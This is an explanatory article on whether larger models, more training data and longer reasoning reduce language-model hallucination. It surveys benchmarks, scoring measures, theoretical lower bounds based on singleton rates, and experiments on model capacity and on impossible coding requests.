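# Do Larger Models, More Training Data and Longer Reasoning Reduce Hallucination? The Evidence, with DeepSeek-R1 as a Test Case

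## What a hallucination is and how it is counted

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as true. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a typical case. Researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation and got three different wrong titles. They also got three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday.

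A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and adding it to the text. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts; a large model has many billions of them. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely. Nothing in this stage labels a sentence as true or false. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that pretraining can teach a model a good deal about the world but encourages text that is plausible, not necessarily accurate. In the next stage, post-training, developers use example answers and rewards to shape how the model responds, including whether it ever admits that it does not know something.

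A reasoning model has learned in post-training to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes such models as learning to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes, abilities that sound as if they should stop a model from making up facts.

Developers can scale a model by giving it more parameters, training it on more text, or letting it use more computation while it answers, mostly by reasoning for longer. This last method is called test-time compute. All three have made models better at many tasks. Whether they also reduce hallucination depends partly on what counts as a hallucination, and researchers differ on that.

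### False to the world, false to the source

A factual hallucination contradicts facts about the world. For example, the chatbot gave three birthdays for Kalai, all of them wrong.

A faithfulness hallucination is a statement that the supplied source text does not support, even if the statement is true. One test item from Jacovi and colleagues supplies an article about a robot that cleans skyscraper windows and tells the model to use only that article to explain how the robots work and what they mean for the people who now do the job. If the reply correctly adds that the Empire State Building has 102 floors, but the article does not contain that fact, the addition is a faithfulness hallucination. A summary that repeats a wrong date from the article is still faithful, because faithfulness depends only on whether the source supports the statement.

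The two kinds of error involve different abilities. Answering from memory relies on parametric knowledge, which is what a model can recall from its parameters, or weights, without looking anything up. To summarise well, a model has to read the source correctly and add nothing to it. A model may be good at one task and poor at the other, so a single "hallucination score" means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

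An abstention is a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". It may be unhelpful, but it makes no false claim. Hedged replies are harder to classify. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI researchers released that year, grades them. Its example question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may also have scored counts as wrong, however unsure it sounds. A reply that tells the user to look it up online counts as an abstention.

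Reasoning errors are also distinct from hallucinations. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 1+1=3, which is a mistake in working something out rather than an invented fact. In practice the two are hard to separate, because most graders see only the final answer. A model that recalls two dates correctly but subtracts them incorrectly gets the same mark as a model that made up both dates. Test designers limit the problem by asking for one fact at a time.

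Some researchers define hallucination more narrowly. *HalluLens* (2025) treats TruthfulQA, a popular test of common misconceptions, as a test of factuality rather than hallucination, because many of the errors it catches are human falsehoods the model learned from its training text. Under the broader, more common definition, a model that repeats a popular myth as fact has still produced a factual hallucination. The narrower definition matters mostly for explaining causes, since copied mistakes and invented ones presumably need different remedies.

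### What the tests ask, and who marks them

The simplest tests put short factual questions to a model that has no access to the web. SimpleQA contains 4,326 of them, for example "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). People wrote the questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. They kept a question only if a second person independently gave the same answer and at least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models was wrong. Because the questions are hard by design, an error rate on SimpleQA is not an estimate of how often a chatbot misleads people in ordinary use.

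Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT compare each reply with the reference answer and grade it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". They checked 300 of these grades themselves and disagreed with two. About 3% of the questions were faulty, some because reputable sources contradict each other.

PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test that asks for publicly available facts about people. OpenAI used it in the April 2025 system card (a safety and testing report) for its o3 and o4-mini models, but did not name the grader. Outsiders can check less of PersonQA than of SimpleQA, because SimpleQA's questions are public.

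*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent drew the questions from authoritative publications, and each model is told to answer only if it is confident. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the replies and can also mark them "partially correct". For a question on the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the correct answer is 24.8, a reply of 25 is partially correct, and a reply of 28.0 is wrong.

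The instruction to answer only when confident matters because an abstention count reflects the wording of the prompt as well as the model. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave a similar instruction to 14 reasoning models. Two of the models then declined most of the questions, and the researchers dropped the instruction for those two.

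Tests of faithfulness supply a document and check the reply against it. The best known is the leaderboard of Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents. In the current version, Vectara asks each model to summarise more than 7,700 articles using only the information in the passage. It grades the summaries with the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which it built solely for this job. HHEM gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, where 0 indicates hallucination and 1 indicates consistency with the source, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated. It leaves refusals out of the calculation and separately publishes each model's answer rate, the share of articles it summarised.

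Google's FACTS Grounding test has 1,719 human-written requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. General-purpose language models judge the replies, and Google uses more than one because models tend to favour their own output. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's second version, which averages the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. A reply fails if it makes a single unsupported claim or evades the request. For example, if a user asks what advantages and drawbacks of wind energy a report presents, and the model says only that wind is clean but has some challenges, the judges disqualify the reply even though the report supports every word. A model that refuses difficult documents can therefore keep a low hallucination rate on Vectara's test but lose marks on FACTS Grounding.

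Cheng and colleagues tested their judge models on 320 replies that people had already rated. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human ratings on 76% of them and GPT-5 on 72%. Roughly four in five of the replies were acceptable, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed slightly more often. However, the team chose its judges by a measure that gives equal weight to recognising good and bad replies, and a judge that passes everything scores badly on it. Small differences between models on such a test deserve little weight. The choice of grader can also matter a great deal. In Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, HHEM and FACTS-style judges gave very different hallucination rates for the same summaries by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

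Long answers are the hardest to grade because one answer may contain dozens of claims. The usual method is to split the answer into claims and check each one. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had its o3 model list the claims in an answer, then look them up on the web in batches of ten and mark each true, false or unsure. In a related check on replies to prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that its automatic grader and human reviewers agreed on 75% of claims. After examining the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader usually caught more errors than the reviewers did.

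The error rate also depends on whether claims or whole answers are counted. If one of an answer's 20 claims is false, the error rate is 5% by claim, but the whole answer counts as wrong. A model that writes longer answers has more chances to fail when whole answers are counted.

HalluHard also checks citations. It starts 950 conversations on law, medicine, research and programming, has a second model ask follow-up questions, and requires the tested model to cite a source for its factual claims. For programming, it looks instead for software packages and functions that do not exist. The grader, a version of GPT-5 mini with web search, opens the cited source, including PDFs, and checks that the source exists and that its contents support the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues show why both checks are necessary with a claim about SimpleQA. It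 cited the right paper with the right details but said that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when SimpleQA's questions are meant to have answers that do not change over time. Checking only that the paper existed would have missed the error. On a sample of just over 120 claims, the grader agreed with human annotators on 97% of the judgments about whether the reference was right and 88% of those about content. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content judgments, so even a better grader could not be expected to agree with them much more often.

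Similar checks now exist for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, but they do not all look for the same fault. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates citations to pages that do not exist from citations to real pages that do not support the claim. The judge in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) gives the same label, "insufficient", to a missing page and a page that supports the claim weakly. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tests separately whether the link works, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. None of these checks establishes that the cited page is correct. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current test covers every step from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source, so an agent that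 accurately quotes an unreliable website can still pass.

### Four measures from the same answers

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 short questions. Model A gets 500 right and 400 wrong, and declines to answer 100. Model B gets 300 right and 70 wrong, and declines to answer 630.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 50% | 30% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 40% | 7% |
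| Error rate among attempted questions | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 44.4% | 18.9% |
| Failure-to-abstain rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + declined) | 80% | 10% |

The error rate is the chance that the model gives a wrong answer to one of these questions. The error rate among attempted questions is the chance that an answer is wrong once the model has given one, which matters to someone deciding whether to believe it. The failure-to-abstain rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. Model A did not get 500 questions right and gave wrong answers to 400 of them, so its failure-to-abstain rate is 80%.

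All three error measures appear in the literature under the name "hallucination rate" or a similar one. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), from OpenAI, uses the name for wrong answers out of all questions, and Zhao and colleagues call the same quantity the "hallucination ratio". *KGHaluBench* (2026) excludes abstentions from the denominator in one of its two rates, which gives a rate among attempted questions. Wei and colleagues report the complement of that rate, "correct given attempted", which would be 55.6% for model A and 81.1% for model B. Jackson and colleagues use the name for the failure-to-abstain rate, as does *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants. Model A's hallucination rate could therefore be reported as 40%, 44.4% or 80%, depending on the measure.

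Jackson and colleagues include partially correct answers in the denominator of their rate but not in the numerator. If 50 of model A's 400 wrong answers were instead partially correct, as in the coal coke example, its rate would fall from 80% to 70%.

Model A knows more than model B, as far as accuracy can show, but it also hallucinates more on all three error measures. Both can be true because how much a model hallucinates depends heavily on what it does when it does not know the answer. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, since it rewards lucky guesses. If model B guessed at all 630 questions it declined and happened to get 60 right, its accuracy would rise from 30% to 36% with no gain in knowledge, and its error rate would rise from 7% to 64%.

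The choice of measure matters just as much when comparing a model with a larger version of itself. Suppose a larger version of model A gets 700 questions right, gets 240 wrong and declines 60. Its error rate falls from 40% to 24%, but its failure-to-abstain rate is still 80%, because it gave a wrong answer to 240 of the 300 questions it did not get right.

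## Why training on text leads a model to invent facts

A model that declined every question it could not answer would never hallucinate, however little it knew, but pretraining does not produce such a model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2026) prove that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. Models also repeat falsehoods found on the web. OpenAI first released the paper as a preprint in September 2025.

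A proof that training on text leads to errors has to account for language models that never err. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false claims, and neither does one that only recites true sentences from its training text. Pretraining rewards a model for matching how likely each statement is in the text at large, and both of these models do that badly. The proof therefore has to link errors to how well a model matches those likelihoods.

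### From writing statements to judging them

A set of plausible statements, such as every sentence that gives some person a birthday, can be divided into V, the valid statements, and E, the errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text is a sample from a probability distribution p, which gives errors zero probability. The pretrained model is a second distribution, p̂ (read "p-hat"), which gives the probability that the model writes each statement.

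Kalai and colleagues define a yes-or-no task called "Is-It-Valid", or IIV, which is to tell whether a statement is valid or an error. Each statement has an equal chance of being a valid one drawn from p or an error picked at random. Any language model can do this task without further training, because it already gives every statement a probability. It answers "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and "error" otherwise.

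The theorem links the model's mistakes on this task to the falsehoods it writes:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the model's generation error rate, the total probability that p̂ gives to the errors.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the rule gets wrong.
- |V| / |E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
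- δ is |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of statements that the model rates above 1/|E|. It is the gap between how often the model writes statements from T and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The rule sometimes accepts an error, but only if the model writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the items, so each accepted error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

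The rule can also reject valid statements. Suppose the valid statements it rejects make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the items in the task. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's own output must also fall below the threshold. Very little of that output can be valid, since there are only |V| valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be errors, which is again about twice the 15% share of mistakes on the task.

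A single unknown birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Without abstentions or leap years, one date is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all. It classifies every error correctly and the one valid date incorrectly, so err_iiv is 1/2. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.73%.

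Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to models that answer prompts. The formula keeps the same form, except that the middle term becomes max_c |V_c| / min_c |E_c|, the largest number of valid replies to any prompt c divided by the smallest number of wrong replies to any prompt.

### Why the last term is small after pretraining

Vempala, who wrote the paper with three OpenAI researchers, pointed out in a talk that the rough version of the theorem cannot be true, because a model that cannot tell valid statements from errors could still avoid hallucination by always saying "I don't know". The term δ accounts for this case. Such a model always gives an answer that is rare in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound no longer implies that the model must hallucinate.

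The theorem therefore matters only for models with a small δ, which is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Calibration does not require much knowledge, because a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated too. Likewise, a model that gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero.

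Pretraining lowers cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. If the model writes the statements in T less often than the text does, we can adjust it by multiplying their probabilities by a factor slightly above one, then shrinking all the probabilities so that they again add up to one. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the size of the slope of the loss as this factor moves away from one. While δ is above zero, some small adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, so training can still reduce it if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

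OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show that the model's confidence on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. The plots support the claim about δ only indirectly, because choosing among A, B, C and D is very different from writing free text.

### Facts that appear once

For facts with no pattern behind them, which Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary, the theorem leads to a number that a developer could in principle count. Each question about such a fact has one correct answer, picked at random from a list of candidates, and the answers to other questions give no clue to it. Birthdays come close to this, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help predict the next person's.

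We can estimate how often a model will face a question of this kind that its training text never answered by using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The method estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next item drawn from a source will be one that the sample does not contain. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once.

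This works because an item picked at random from a sample of N is new to the other N − 1 exactly when it is a singleton, meaning that it appears only once in the sample. The share of singletons is therefore the chance that a randomly picked item is new to the rest. According to the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the estimate from a million items is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass with 99% probability.

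The remaining step concerns questions that the training text does not answer. Since training reveals nothing about their answers, one can imagine that nature picks the answers only after training ends. By then the model is fixed, and so is the rule for judging statements. Suppose the rule accepts a fraction q of the candidate answers to some question. It rejects the correct answer with probability 1 − q and accepts a random wrong one with an average probability of q. Half of the test items are valid and half are errors, so the expected misclassification is (1 − q + q)/2, which is 1/2 whatever q is. Doubling it, as the theorem requires, gives back the whole missing mass. The singleton rate, sr, estimates that mass, and with at least 99% probability:

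err ≥ sr − 2 / min_c |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples. The 2 appears because each question has two valid replies, the correct answer and "I don't know". The √N term allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. The pretrained model should then get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong, or more. With 364 wrong dates per person, the first correction lowers this bound by 0.55 percentage points. With a billion training examples, the sampling term lowers it by another 0.50 points, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18.9% if δ is zero. With only a million examples, the sampling term grows to 11.8 points and the guaranteed minimum drops to 7.7%, so the 20% approximation holds only for very large training sets.

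The number of people who appear once indicates how often a birthday question will concern someone the text never covered. The model may still answer correctly about the people who appear once, since it could have memorised their birthdays. The 20% is a share of questions, asked as often as they come up in the training distribution, rather than a share of all people. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because celebrities come up often and their birthdays appear many times.

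No calibrated model is sure to do much better, but one can do about this well. Kalai and colleagues describe a procedure that memorises every answer in the text. For a question the text did not answer, it says "I don't know" as often as the training distribution does for that question, and otherwise guesses at random. Its error rate is at most

sr − sr / (max_c |E_c| + 1) + 13 / √N

again with at least 99% probability. In the birthday example with a billion training examples, that is just under 20%. The procedure also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A calibrated model learns how often the text declines a question, which is different from learning to decline when it lacks the answer itself.

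### The calibration theorem of 2023

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already reached a similar bound for models that write without a prompt. Their example is a post saying that a named person had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting text well. Generating text has a different aim, and if the same model uses the same probabilities to compose its own posts, almost all of them will be false, because there are far more possible combinations of person, food, place and day than lunches that took place.

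Their bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 · (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7 / √n

The monofact rate is the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If half of the posts about lunch in the training text appeared only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunch posts it wrote. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes that simple statistics of the training data can be used to estimate a model's hallucination rate, provided the model is well enough calibrated.

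Kalai and Vempala define calibration in terms of facts. They group all possible pieces of information by how likely the model is to write them, and the model is calibrated if, in each group, the average probability in real text equals the model's probability. Miscalibration is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two match in every group. They avoid a word-by-word definition because the old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were calibrated word by word but mostly produced gibberish. Their definition also differs from calibration of a chatbot's stated confidence, which means, for example, that the chatbot is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure.

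Kalai and Vempala say that their result does not make hallucination inevitable for all language models. Pretraining favors calibration, but post-training can make a model less calibrated. The inequality still holds for a post-trained model, but if miscalibration is larger than the monofact rate, the minimum hallucination rate it guarantees is zero. The 2025 preprint from OpenAI describes a simple system that avoids hallucination. It uses a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Proofs of inevitability based on the theory of computation are separate from this result. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucinations after post-training mostly to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

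However, giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the main assumptions of the 2023 framework but drop calibration, and show that any model that writes statements absent from its training text will, with high probability, hallucinate. If at most one unseen statement in 10,000 is true, then with at least 99% probability, at least 99% of the new statements the model writes are false. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements puts most of it on false ones. Concentrating it on a few does not help, because nothing in the training text indicates which of them are true.

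This conclusion is strong, but it assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That assumption fails for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can correctly add two numbers that never appeared together in its training text. The framework also defines a fact as anything the source of the text could contain, so a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it wrote something true that Wikipedia leaves out. The result is best applied to arbitrary facts, for which the assumption is reasonable. To reduce hallucination about those facts, post-training has to make the model write fewer new statements or supply information that the text lacked. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination while the model continues to write new statements.

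### A test on small models

The theory is hard to check on a commercial model because outsiders rarely have the training text and each fact can be phrased in countless ways. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built small models and controlled both the training text and the phrasing. They began with bigram models, which generate each item from the one before it. The facts were lists of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Each model trained on 10,000 of these lists and then generated 10,000 more. By changing how often facts repeated in the training data, Miao and Kearns moved the monofact rate from 0% to 100%. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with it, from about 0% to about 50%.

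If the models had been perfectly calibrated, the bound would have required a hallucination rate of nearly 100% at the top of that range. But miscalibration rose along with the monofact rate, so the lower figure does not contradict the theory, though it does mean that the monofact rate alone poorly predicts the exact hallucination rate. Miao and Kearns found that the numerical relationship varied considerably between models and data sets, and they treat the theory as a qualitative guide.

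They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from Google's T5 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-2 family, on invented biographies with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer one-off facts hallucinated less and learned faster.

To disturb calibration while keeping the monofact rate fixed, Miao and Kearns repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training. In the smallest T5 model, this cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about where it had been before the repetition. Without the repetition, accuracy continued to improve slowly, but hallucination stayed higher.

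The theory predicts that trade-off, but the 40% figure does not carry over to the other family. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, repeating facts at the end of training increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Neither paper's bound explains why the timing should matter. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may become more likely to bring up the repeated facts unprompted. Its hallucination rate would then fall partly because it states those facts more often, which would not help a user who asks about something else.

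The experiments support the direction of the theory's predictions, but they used only small models and tidy, artificial facts. Kalai and Vempala also reviewed the paper.

### Which errors better models should fix

The link to Is-It-Valid is useful because researchers have studied the causes of misclassification for decades. If a pattern separates valid statements from errors, a good enough model can learn it, err_iiv falls, and the bound no longer implies that the model must write errors. Spelling is the clearest example, since its rules apply in every sentence of the training text and pretrained models rarely break them.

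Some models make errors because they are too limited to capture a pattern in the text. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from only the previous two. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of…", it uses only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the same sentence beginning with "He" is equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time. A model with enough context to include the pronoun does not have this problem.

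Counting letters is a modern example. The preprint from OpenAI reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K rather than as individual letters. Counting letters follows a rule that a model can learn, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got the correct answer of one by spelling the word out before counting.

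Invented citations of books and articles are hard to explain by the rarity of facts alone. Publications usually appear many times, on authors' web pages, in indexes and in other papers, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references were among the most notorious early hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models were poor at storing what the text contained. This is consistent with the bound, which gives only a minimum, so a model can hallucinate heavily even where the singleton rate is near zero. A better model should make fewer of these errors, and should rarely get national capitals wrong because the text repeats them so often.

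For arbitrary facts, however, the singleton bound holds for any training method and any number of parameters, so a larger model trained on the same text has the same minimum error rate as long as it stays calibrated. It can retain more of that text, which brings its error rate closer to the minimum. To go below the minimum, the model needs text that covers more of the facts, a source to look them up in, or post-training that teaches it to abstain.

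Some errors may also remain even with more parameters or better memory. A model may copy a popular myth from its training text, or fail on a trick question unlike anything in that text. Other tasks, such as breaking a strong cipher, may take too much computation, in which case the honest reply is "I don't know".

### What the theory assumes

To show that false text is not the only cause of hallucination, Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors. Real text does contain errors, which a model may reproduce, so they expect real error rates to be higher than the bound.

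The argument about prompts is less secure. The theorem assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains, and the preprint says that one may expect more errors when they don't. That holds for people who ask about their neighbours, but people who ask mostly about celebrities will see fewer invented birthdays than the bound suggests.

The mathematics also assumes a finite set of plausible replies, with one way to write each arbitrary fact. This fits a birthday in a fixed format better than a biography, which counts as one error whether it contains one false date or twenty. Few facts are completely arbitrary, either. Kalai and Vempala note that if many people eat the same lunch every day, a model could learn their habits and make fewer false claims about what they ate. A hometown or an employer is also often partly predictable, so the singleton rate may overstate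 how many errors a good model must make.

The singleton bound also assumes that the model answers from memory. If a search tool puts the right birthday into the prompt, the prompt determines the answer and the bound does not apply. If the search fails, the model again has to guess or abstain. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical reason for a model to add unsupported claims to a summary, since it could check each claim against the source document. The theory therefore explains factual hallucinations about rare facts but not the faithfulness hallucinations that Vectara and Google measure.

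## What a larger model gets right and what it still invents

A model with more parameters can store more facts, so it should guess less often. In most measurements, larger models state fewer falsehoods than smaller ones. The gains are uneven, though, and small when a request mentions something that sounds real but does not exist.

### How much a parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage directly. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, and trained small models on this text alone. Because the facts were random, a model could get them right only by storing them.

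They measured the stored knowledge in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no choice. Picking one of 200 birth cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and all of one person's details except the name take 47.6 bits. The probabilities a trained model gives to the correct details give a lower bound on the bits it has stored. Dividing that bound by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity ratio. The best models reached about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. After fine-tuning, the models could also answer questions about the people, so they had done more than memorise sentences.

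The figure of 2 bits holds only if training presents each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, capacity drops to about 1 bit per parameter. Useless text lowers it further. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts at 100 exposures fell by another factor of 20. For a model with 7 billion parameters, these ratios work out as follows:

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Bits stored | People stored |
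|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk | 2 | 14 billion | 294 million |
| 100 exposures, no junk | 1 | 7 billion | 147 million |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk | 0.05 | 350 million | 7.4 million |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together. But the table's figures are extrapolated from models with at most about half a billion parameters, and the first row describes ideal training. Doubling the parameters would double every number in the last column without changing how often the training text repeats a fact. A fact that appears only once in that text is far outside the range they tested, so 2 bits per parameter is best read as an upper limit for well-repeated facts.

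Commercial and open models recall more as they grow, but with diminishing returns. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on about 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The models had between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of size, which accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Each tenfold increase in parameters therefore adds roughly the same number of percentage points.

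Li explains this by how unevenly facts occur on the web. A few facts appear constantly and many hardly ever appear, so extra capacity goes to increasingly rare facts. Some of the hardest questions name a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations and ask for their subfield and one verifiable detail, such as a paper or a co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not answer these reliably.

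Newer models did not measurably beat older ones of the same size on Li's questions, although small recent models often match much larger old ones on reasoning tests. Better training methods can let a smaller model have the same skill, but the model still has to store arbitrary facts, such as the founding year of an obscure museum.

Li's score measures only accuracy, so the rising line shows that models know more, but not that they hallucinate less. Li gives an example of the difference. For three years, Li and a few colleagues asked new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the contest but invented names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real titles from the 2023 contest.

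GPT-4o had learned enough about Hackergame to write about it, but not enough to be accurate. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked several models 350 short questions. The models often gave wrong answers about obscure but real artworks and research papers, yet were more likely to abstain when the work was fictitious. They suggest that an obscure item leaves some traces in the training text, so a guess has a chance of being right. If so, a larger model would still guess about subjects it only partly knows, but those subjects would be more obscure.

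### Requests that nobody can fulfil

Extra size helps with some programming requests but not others. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 270 requests that nobody can fulfil. Some contradict a theorem, such as a request for an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others mention a package that does not exist. A package is ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or crates.io for Rust.

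A good reply points out the problem. A reply counted as a hallucination if the model wrote the code anyway, even after a warning. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with human labels on 94% of 138 sampled replies. The table gives the share of requests that led to a hallucination.

| Model size | All requests | Theoretically impossible | Nonexistent packages and features | npm and Rust packages only |
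|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 77% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion (8 models) | 51% | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 40% | 32% | 61% | 85% |

A model can learn famous impossibility results from the many textbooks and lectures that cover them, and apply them to new requests. But no text states that a package name nobody has published is missing. To detect this from memory, a model would need to have memorised nearly the whole registry and have a way to check that it had.

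Models probably have enough capacity to store the name of every package on npm. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, counted about 3.4 million of them. Even at 50 bits per name, the full list of names would take 170 million bits, or about 1% of what a 7-billion-parameter model could hold under ideal training. But ordinary training text rarely mentions most of these packages, and nothing in pretraining rewards the model for treating an unfamiliar name as a warning sign.

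One prompt was a request for help with dotenv-vault-lite, an npm package that does not exist. Sixteen of the 17 models wrote code for it. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Such inventions are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under the package's name, and a developer who follows the model's instructions then installs it.

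The cleanest test of size compares OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which have about 21 billion and 117 billion parameters and share a training recipe. Both hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The larger model did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and no better on nonexistent packages and features (80% against 79%).

Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token. Their active parameter counts, 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion, are much closer than their totals, but the total seems to matter more for stored facts. In Li's data, total parameters predicted how well such models recalled facts better than active parameters did. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity while using under 9% of their parameters at a time.

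Dasu and colleagues ran the 12 smaller models with their parameters rounded to 4 bits and the five larger ones at full precision. This difference may account for part of the larger models' advantage, because rounding to 4 bits cut the amount of knowledge a model could store by more than half in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. The smaller gpt-oss model tied with the larger one despite running at the lower precision.

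Size also poorly predicted how often individual models hallucinated. Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion parameters, hallucinated on 37% of all requests, while DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion, did so on 53%. MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion, was the only model that improved substantially on requests involving nonexistent packages and features, hallucinating on 31% of them. Across those requests, the link between model size and hallucination rate fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

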